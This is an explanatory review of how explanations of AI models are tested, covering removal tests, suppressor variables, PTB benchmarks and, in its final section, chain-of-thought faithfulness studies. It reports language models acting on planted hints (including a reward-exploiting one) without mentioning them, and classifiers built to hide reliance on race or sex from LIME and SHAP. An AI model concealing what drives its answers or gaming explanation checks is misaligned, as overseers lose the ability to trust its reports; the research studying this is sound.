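A method can therefore raise its score by producing compact blobs. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring finished maps with filters that have no access to the model and so cannot add information about it. The blurred maps still scored better in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the filter and on whether the test was ROAR or ROAD. This may explain part of the 2018 result, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects.

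### The replacement value

Every removal test must replace the missing feature with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which explanation does best on the test. Take a credit score equal to twice the income plus the savings, and an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 5. If the tester replaces removed values with zero, removing income lowers the score by 4 points and removing savings lowers it by 5, so the best explanation ranks savings first. If the tester uses the average applicant's values, say an income of 1 and savings of 4, the losses are 2 and 1, and income comes first. Both rankings are right, because the first compares the applicant with somebody who has no income or savings and the second with an average applicant.

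Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this for all linear models. With zeros as the replacement, or baseline, the best possible deletion score goes to methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value. With random noise added instead, only the weights matter. (Their proof for noise seems to have the order backwards, since positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, but the best order still changes with the baseline.)

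They then tested 11 baselines on an image classifier, using 14,000 explanations. The baselines included black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. Changing the baseline greatly changed how explanation methods ranked on the deletion test. Insertion rankings were much steadier, but because the test mostly measured how quickly a method got the model back to familiar images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, did not make the rankings stable.

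None of the 11 baselines removed information well without also making the images strange. Most were not neutral either, because the classifier confidently assigned them to a class. Filling the gap with a realistic picture from an image generator fails on the wolf classifier, because the generator would replace the snow with more snow and so keep the evidence that decided the output.

Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each model. They start from the typical frequencies of natural images and search for an image that produces zero activity just before the network's last layer, so that it contains nothing the model can use. This baseline removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. But the search may not find the best such image, and it requires access to the model's internals. A better balance between the two measures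 also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

### Features that can replace each other

Input features can be redundant, like the two internal units in the earlier example of overdetermination. If a model outputs max(A, B), the larger of two features, and both equal 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. Removing only one feature at a time would therefore make both look unimportant.

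Removing features cumulatively helps only partly. If we add a third feature, C, that has no effect, the deletion test correctly gives a better score to the order A, B, C than to A, C, B. The insertion test gives both orders the same score, because restoring A alone brings the output back to 1, so an explanation that overlooks B still gets a perfect score on that test.

ROAR has a similar difficulty. If features A and B always carry the same information, a network retrained without A can use B, and accuracy doesn't fall until both are gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and hoped that removing features in several stages would expose such groups through a sudden drop in accuracy. Redundancy is common in images, as the 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows. A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because explanations score well on these tests for naming suppressor variables,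 which are unrelated to the target and only cancel noise in another feature.

The thorough solution is to try every combination of features, but 20 features already have more than a million combinations. Shapley values in principle average over all of them, and would give A and B half the credit each. This division is fair, but removing A would change nothing, and a reader could easily conclude from the split that it would halve the output.

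### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

Some users avoid the disputes about removal tests by choosing a method for its mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two popular properties, completeness and linearity, guarantee little. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

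The theorem is that somebody who sees only the importance scores from a complete and linear method cannot, in general, do better than guessing on questions such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score. Any set of importance scores can come from models that respond to the change in opposite ways.

A model that computes a credit score from income alone shows why. Suppose the baseline income of £20,000 gets a score of 0.5, and the applicant's income of £50,000 gets 0.8. Completeness forces the attribution to income to be 0.3. This holds whether the score rises steadily with income or climbs to 0.9 at £45,000 and then falls, passing 0.8 at £50,000. But a raise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

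The result assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question (one distant training example is enough), and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in several places, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models. Asking only about extremely small changes does not solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients, because their scores still depend on how the model behaves at the distant baseline. The plain gradient does answer questions about such small changes correctly.

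This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about any particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, an inference that does not hold in general. They advise stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help, the tester can enter several higher incomes and read the results.

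### Predicting the output from the named features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose AXE, a method that avoids artificial inputs. It is based on the idea that the important features should be enough to predict the model's output. For each person in a dataset, AXE takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the people who are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the first person. The score is the share of correct predictions. For a diabetes prediction on which four explanation methods disagreed, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

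The main experiment used models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but ignored it on the artificial inputs that those methods generate, so the methods reported a harmless feature as important. Rawal and colleagues wrote one set of explanations that named the protected attribute and others that named the harmless features, then checked which set each metric scored higher. AXE scored the true explanations higher in all ten set-ups. A metric that measures how much the output changes when the top features change was wrong in three, and one that does the same for the unimportant features was wrong in seven.

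That is good evidence against relying on the two older metrics when a provider may be cheating. It is weaker evidence for AXE, because the test used models that each decided on a single feature, which suited AXE: people who shared that feature nearly always got the same output. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. If postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that names postcode as important will score well even when the model uses only race. Removing postcode from the input would expose the error. Stand-ins like this are common in discrimination cases.

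### Shared tools and open choices

An outsider can run most of these tests. Deletion, insertion and ROAD require only sending altered inputs to the model and reading its scores, and AXE requires only a table of real inputs and the model's outputs. ROAR also requires the training data and a lot of computing power.

Several free tools save testers from writing the code themselves. Quantus is a software library for evaluating feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in it, including ROAD, which cover faithfulness, robustness, complexity, agreement with a marked region, randomisation tests and formal axioms. Its companion, MetaQuantus, tests the metrics themselves by checking whether their scores stay stable under changes too small to matter and respond to changes that should ruin an explanation. A metric can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing, but failing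 them is a good reason not to use it.

OpenXAI supplies datasets, models, explanation methods and metrics so that different researchers can run the same comparison. Rawal and colleagues used it to compare six explanation methods with random scores, on data about credit, income and reoffending. The two metrics that change the inputs ranked the random scores surprisingly high. OpenXAI's other metrics compare explanations with the coefficients of a simple linear model, which it treats as the right answer. Rawal and colleagues object that this gives everybody in the dataset the same right answer, although an explanation of one decision should depend on the person.

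The VXAI catalogue sorts the metrics from the 362 publications into 41 groups by the quality they measure, the kind of explanation they suit and how far they interfere with the input or the model. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) publishes it online with notes on known weaknesses. For example, the entry on judging one explanation method by its agreement with another includes a warning that both may have the same biases. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics against each other, and they report that few have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

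These tools standardise the calculations and some of the test data. The user still chooses the metric, the replacement value (the baseline), the order of removal, the number of features to remove at each step and the pass mark. With eleven baselines and two tests, deletion and insertion, the same explanations can get 22 results. The inventor of a method can compute all 22 and publish the most flattering, and Picard and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline allows this. The bias can also be unintentional. Rawal and colleagues show that many metrics of this kind measure how well an explanation fits the model's outputs on artificial inputs near the original. LIME optimises nearly the same quantity to produce its explanations, which gives it an advantage on these metrics.

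A tester can limit this freedom by fixing the metrics and baselines before seeing any results and reporting every score. Song and colleagues also recommend publishing a measure of each map's blurriness alongside its ROAR score, so that readers can see whether a method scored well because its maps were blurry.

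## Test data with known answers from a national measurement institute

Nobody knows the right explanation for a model trained on ordinary data, so researchers use removal tests as a substitute for comparing explanations with it. Researchers who generate the data themselves can make that comparison, because they decide which features carry information about the target, the quantity the model has to predict. Much of this work comes from Stefan Haufe's group at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national measurement institute. The group's main finding is that many popular explanation methods give importance to features unrelated to the target.

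### Suppressor variables

These features are suppressor variables, which improve a prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading can be harmless in one patient and worrying in another. A good model corrects the reading for age, so age improves the predictions even though it would be useless on its own.

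Their Example A reduces this to two features. The target $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. $X_2$ is pure noise and independent of $Y$. But its noise is correlated with the noise in $X_1$, so a model can subtract some multiple $k$ of $X_2$ to clean up $X_1$:

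$$X_1 - kX_2 = Y + (H_1 - kH_2)$$

The noise in brackets has variance $s_1^2 - 2kcs_1s_2 + k^2s_2^2$, which is smallest when $k = cs_1/s_2$. The weights of the best linear model are therefore in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

and the variance of the remaining noise is $s_1^2(1-c^2)$.

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio is −1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$, so the feature unrelated to the target gets the larger weight in absolute value. Including $X_2$ lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%, though a model using only $X_2$ would be right half the time. The size of a weight depends on the units. Measuring both features in standard deviations would give $X_1$ the larger weight, 0.94 to 0.50, but no change of units would make the weight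 of $X_2$ zero.

In Example B, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$ is again independent of $Y$, so a model that adds the two features recovers $Y$ exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, although the model's output is independent of $X_2$.

### Which methods give importance to a suppressor

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition for explanations, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The condition is not sufficient, since a method could meet it and still get the relative importance of the features wrong.

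Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods report about the best model for Example A. With the values above, the results for $X_2$ are:

| Method | Result for $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.71 |
| LIME | Roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −0.71 times the value of $X_2$ |
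| Nearest counterfactual | Changes $X_2$ slightly more than $X_1$ |
| Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the cases | Squared error rises by 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping, which removes the feature | Squared error rises by 0.25 |
| Pattern, the covariance between the feature and the model's output | 0 |
| FIRM, the variation in average output between cases with different values of the feature | 0 |

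Integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and the usual form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also give importance to $X_2$. Partial dependence plots show the average output when every case gets the same value of a feature, and LRP works back through the network to divide the output among the inputs. Calculating SHAP with realistic combinations of features avoids the independence shortcut, but the share of $X_2$ is still not zero, and it then depends on the value of $X_1$ as well.

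Pattern and FIRM give the right result because they use the correlations in the training data, which the other methods mostly ignore. The best model subtracts exactly enough of $X_2$ to make the covariance between its output and $X_2$ zero. You can't tell this from the weights alone, because if the two features were independent, the same weights would mean that the model was combining two separate pieces of evidence. This is true even of a linear model that anyone can read, which is another reason to test "interpretable" models too.

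Removal tests have the same fault. When a tester removes $X_2$, accuracy falls from 97% to 87%, which seems to show that $X_2$ is important. Retraining the model, as ROAR does, doesn't help, because the best model without $X_2$ also reaches only 87%. If the data also contained a completely useless third feature, an explanation that ranked $X_2$ above that feature would do better on a removal test than one that gave both a score of zero.

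### Faithful to the model or to the data

The obvious objection is that the model does respond to $X_2$. If $X_2$ rises by 1 and $X_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 0.71, so a nonzero score for $X_2$ is faithful to the model, and a score of zero would hide this dependence. If the sensor measuring $X_2$ broke, the predictions would get worse, and an engineer would want to know why.

Several researchers therefore derive the right answer from the model instead of the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose weights are specified and calculates the correct attributions from those weights and a chosen baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by intervening on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Bastings and colleagues' protocol for text models. They plant known words in the training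 data as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution ranks them near the top.

Haufe and colleagues accept that the model puts weight on $X_2$, but reply that no single explanation can answer everybody's questions, as in the earlier hiring-model example. A doctor who reads that age is important will probably conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. A counterfactual can also mislead, because changing a suppressor changes the model's output without changing the patient's condition.

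Example B shows that even the phrase "the model uses this feature" is ambiguous. If $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same. The output changes only if somebody edits $X_2$ in the input and leaves $X_1$ alone, as most explanation methods do.

The reply shows that being faithful to the model is not enough for the doctor, but not that explanations based on the data are better for everyone. Pattern has the same weakness as AXE, since it can give importance to postcode when the model uses only race. Someone investigating discrimination needs to know both what the model responds to and how each feature relates to the target, and which of the two an explanation describes.

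### Checking a feature's role in the data

A tester who has a sample of the data can check whether an important feature is a suppressor. It probably is if it is useless on its own, correlates with a useful feature and improves the predictions when added to the model. In Example A, $X_2$ has a correlation of zero with the target and 0.53 with $X_1$, and adding it to the model raises accuracy by ten percentage points. This check requires recorded outcomes as well as inputs, so an auditor who can only query the model cannot do it.

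Wilming and colleagues do not expect every suppressor in real data to be completely unrelated to the target, and it is unclear how much importance a slightly associated one should get. Features can also matter only in combination. Suppose the target is whether two switches are in the same position. Neither switch alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Checking one feature at a time would dismiss both, and so would a strict reading of the statistical association property, which is about single features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that interacting features need clearer definitions of importance. To tell an interacting feature from a suppressor, the tester has to know something about how the data were generated.

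### Images, brain scans and text

The group's benchmarks apply the same idea to larger problems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used 8-by-8-pixel images. Two blobs on the left carried the class information, and two distractor blobs along the top overlapped with them in one corner. SHAP, LRP, permutation importance and several other methods failed to reject the suppressor pixels.

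Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this to non-linear problems. Their images, usually 64 by 64 pixels, contain shapes from the game Tetris, and the model has to classify each image by its shapes. There are four tasks:

- A T-shape appears near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right.
- The positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
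- The shape appears anywhere in the image and in any of four orientations.
- Both shapes appear, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds (random noise, smoothed noise and ordinary photographs), which makes 12 datasets. Smoothing creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share noise, so a model can use pixels beside a shape to remove noise from the shape itself.

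The right answer is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. When the shapes have fixed positions, the answer includes both positions, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. In the matching task, it also includes both shapes, although neither is associated with the class on its own. The benchmark is more sensible on this point than the group's formal definition.

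A model may also rely on only some of the right pixels, and an explanation that correctly shows this should not be scored lower for it. One of the scores therefore measures only the share of total importance that falls on the right pixels. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move to match them. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) review the group's results in *EXACT* and report that popular methods often did not clearly beat random scores and could do worse than simple edge detectors.

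The brain-scan benchmark is more realistic. It uses scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The lesions resemble white spots that occur in ageing brains, and the researchers know exactly where they are. In each image, the lesions are either all round or all irregular, and the model has to tell which. Explanations were better for models with more extensive pre-training and for those pre-trained on similar scans. The group has also published a text dataset balanced by gender, which researchers can use to measure bias in explanations of models that classify text by gender.

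### A method designed to avoid false positives

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to complex models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a simple local model such as the one LIME fits. It then takes real training examples close to the input and calculates

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

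where $x_j$ is a feature, $\tilde{y}$ is the simple model's output and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the result stable. Closer examples count for more. The simple model ties the explanation to the model's behaviour, and the covariance removes suppressors, as in Example A.

PatternLocal clearly did best on the Tetris tasks with moving or matching shapes, except when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. Edge detectors did as well or better in that case, because the shapes have sharp edges. PatternLocal came close to last on the brain scans. Its average earth mover's distance (lower is better) was 0.166, compared with 0.171 for LIME, 0.131 for one edge detector and 0.101 for integrated gradients. About 3% of the importance it assigned fell on the lesions, compared with 11% for integrated gradients.

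Gjølbye and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison counts only scores above 0.9, since users look mainly at the most important regions. PatternLocal then had the lowest distance, 0.102. But 17% of its importance fell on the lesions, compared with 46% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly between images. Their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. They also tuned any adjustable settings by comparing each method's explanations with the known answers, which nobody can do on real data.

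### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Another experiment from the group is harder to dismiss as a dispute about definitions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second version, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

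The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. They ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on dog and cat photographs. An explanation should therefore give the watermark more importance for these networks than for the others.

The importance that the five tested methods gave to the watermark area depended little on whether the watermark had been informative during training, which explained at most 3% of the variation. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and gave it much less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels. Researchers had earlier cited highlighted watermarks as proof that LRP could reveal what a model had wrongly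 learned. Clark and colleagues conclude that such successes may be coincidences, because the methods respond to conspicuous parts of an image whether or not the model learned to rely on them.

But they discarded the plus and minus signs of the scores before comparing them. The randomisation tests showed that signs can contain most of the information about a model, so signed maps might have distinguished the networks better.

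### Whether the results carry over to real data

Data with known answers may not resemble the data on which people use explanations. PatternLocal ranked near the top on one of the group's benchmarks and near the bottom on another. Gevaert (2024), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, similarly found that results on one dataset may not carry over to others. Nobody knows how common harmful suppressors are in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that their frequency is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

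A trained model may also fail to learn the rule that produced the data. For *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, a doctoral project presented in 2025, Moustafa generated 4,082 artificial tables from combinations of 12 rules and trained a standard model on each. The benchmark consists of 11 of these tables, chosen to cover the range from worst to best model performance, and treats the features in the rule as the right explanation. But on the hardest tables, which count most toward the total score, the model may not have learned the rule, and an explanation that faithfully shows this would score badly. Gjølbye and colleagues reduced this problem by using only models that were at least 90% accurate, though even an accurate model may have learned a different way to get the answer.

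Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can provide only partial validation. Success on Tetris shapes is weak evidence that a method will work on mammograms. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling methods out, because a method that fails on a linear model with two features has a fault that users should know about.

### From information needs to validation

Haufe and colleagues blame many of these failures on the order in which researchers work. Somebody invents an algorithm, applies it to selected examples and then looks for a purpose. They propose a process in six steps that starts from the purpose, which would look roughly like this for a doctor using a diagnostic model:

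1. Find out what users need to know, through interviews, questionnaires or panels. The doctor wants to know which parts of a scan are related to the disease.
2. State the need as a formal problem. An explanation may highlight only features that are statistically associated with the disease.
3. Design a method to solve that problem, such as Pattern.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirement, as Wilming and colleagues did for Example A.
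5. Test it on data with known answers, such as the scans with artificial lesions.
6. Improve its other qualities, such as robustness to small changes in the input.

Stating a problem formally can also show that the available information is not enough to solve it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, the search for the smallest changes that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. After stating this problem formally, Karimi and colleagues showed that a general solution requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observed data cannot provide. They then developed methods for cases where this knowledge is incomplete.

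The group's work is strongest in its mathematics and benchmarks. It argues for the statistical association property mostly from what people assume when they hear that a feature is important. Interviews with doctors or regulators would strengthen that argument.

### What metrology institutes do

National metrology institutes make measurements comparable. A hospital laboratory that measures cholesterol can check its instrument with a reference material, a sample whose concentration an institute has certified. Institutes also organise comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same sample, so a laboratory with a faulty procedure stands out. The hospital's result is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to an agreed unit.

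Datasets with known answers could serve as reference materials for explanation methods. PTB has developed such datasets partly through Metrology for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (M4AIM), a programme funded by the German economics ministry. M4AIM also helped fund Haufe and colleagues' proposal and EXACT, a prototype platform for comparing explanation methods.

A researcher who uses EXACT downloads training data and a trained model, writes an explanation method in a standard template and uploads the code. The platform runs the code on test images that it keeps secret, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. It then scores the results against the known answers and adds them to a public ranking. As of 2024, Clark and colleagues had tried the prototype only on the Tetris images. They planned to add the brain scans and an earlier dataset, to host the platform on PTB's servers,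 and later to include text and tables.

EXACT resembles a comparison between laboratories, but it has no equivalent of traceability yet. The correctness of an explanation has no agreed unit, and a score on Tetris images comes with no estimate of how well the method will work on a hospital's own scans. Because the platform tests methods, a good ranking doesn't validate the explanation of a particular patient's diagnosis.

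PTB has no commercial AI model to defend, so it is more independent than a provider. But Haufe helped to develop Pattern, PatternLocal and the benchmarks that favour them over other methods. Laboratories that did not invent any of the competing methods should repeat the comparisons before a regulator relies on the results.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has taken a broader approach. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) advise developers on testing the data as well as the model. They recommend checking that each value has the right type and falls within the expected range, because an algorithm may otherwise produce a plausible result from faulty inputs without an error message. They also recommend checking whether some groups are under-represented. Healthy people may be rare in a set of brain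 scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, for example, because people seldom have a scan without a reason. Deleting a sensitive feature such as race is not enough to prevent bias, since a model can often infer it from an address.

Adel and colleagues distinguish validation, which checks that a system meets its users' needs, from verification, which checks that it meets its specification. A clinician's need for explanations falls under validation, and testing whether the system produces them correctly falls under verification. Adel and colleagues consider explanations harder to measure than accuracy, partly because two clinicians may disagree about whether the same explanation is sound. Haufe and colleagues would not rely on clinicians' judgment to decide this, since experts can reject a correct explanation that relies on a pattern unknown to them, or accept a false one that matches their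 beliefs.

The NPL report also recommends third-party testing where developers lack the necessary skills or where regulation requires an independent assessment. It warns that this can put confidential data and the developer's reputation at risk. Developers will find it hard to avoid sharing data if they want an outside tester to check for suppressors, because that check needs real inputs and outcomes.

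## Checking a language model's account of its own reasons

Removal tests and datasets with known answers suit explanations that consist of scores. A language model explains its own answers in sentences, which usually read well whether or not they are true. A sentence such as "I chose B because the patient is over 60" does not rank features for a tester to remove, so researchers had to devise other tests.

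An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model writes it first and uses it as input when producing the answer. But the answer may already be determined before the model writes the first step.

### Early tests

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the hint test to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They biased the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

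In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question concerned a country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

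They scored each set of questions by how often such changes altered the answer. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed.

| Questions | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
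| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions. Reasoning also influenced the answers to logic puzzles but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that its content mattered rather than its exact wording.

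After reasoning, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the large model did on seven of the eight sets, probably because the large model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, three of four models depended more on their reasoning in languages with fewer resources, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.51. The fourth model showed no such pattern.

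A low score can therefore be harmless. A model that can answer an easy question without writing out its reasons may still give accurate ones. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful. They could not independently observe what the model computed, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that an explanation was faithful.

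### Hints that models use but do not mention

Developers later began to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the models exam and graduate-level science questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what influenced the answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than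 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints were a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given this answer before, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer that the grading software would mark correct, an answer obtained through unauthorised access, and a reordering of the options that always put the wrong answer first. The five hints that added text switched 10,276 responses to the wrong answer.

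Young then used two automatic methods to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any chain of thought containing certain keywords as acknowledging the hint, and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
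|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of judge even changes how the hints rank by how often models acknowledge them. A model may write that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge that looks for whether the answer depended on the hint may not. Young did not check either judge against human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

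Rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Size explained only 7% of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Rates from different hint studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same hints and the same judge.

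Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Reordering the options added no text to the prompt, yet 186 answers moved to the target. Only 650 answers switched when the hint was a supposed earlier answer, so even a modest number of accidental switches would make the models look noticeably less candid about that hint.

A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked only for one of the options, which gave the model little reason to add anything. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

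### Omission and unfaithfulness

An explanation can leave out an important factor and still be right about the factors it names. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied two other tests to the same chains of thought.

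One test replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one as much as 60%. The other test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought that researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

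Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question to see whether a model would eventually mention the hint. One model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the metadata or was a set of black squares marking an answer. Zaman and Srivastava take the improvement as evidence that a single chain of thought is often just incomplete. That may be right, but a user normally reads only one explanation.

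Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. For each question,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

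As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In the actual tests with the professor's hint, the average indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

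So these chains of thought affected the answers, but that doesn't make them good explanations. A hint could lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the argument could then lead it to answer B. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, but the reader still wouldn't learn why the model argued for B.

The automatic judge in this study was inaccurate. Only 36% of the chains of thought that it labeled as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of all the chains that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. The experiment with repeated attempts depends more directly on the judge.

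### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because newer models follow planted hints less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. The paper proposes forward simulation, in which an observer uses an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. The observers can be people, but this study used language models.

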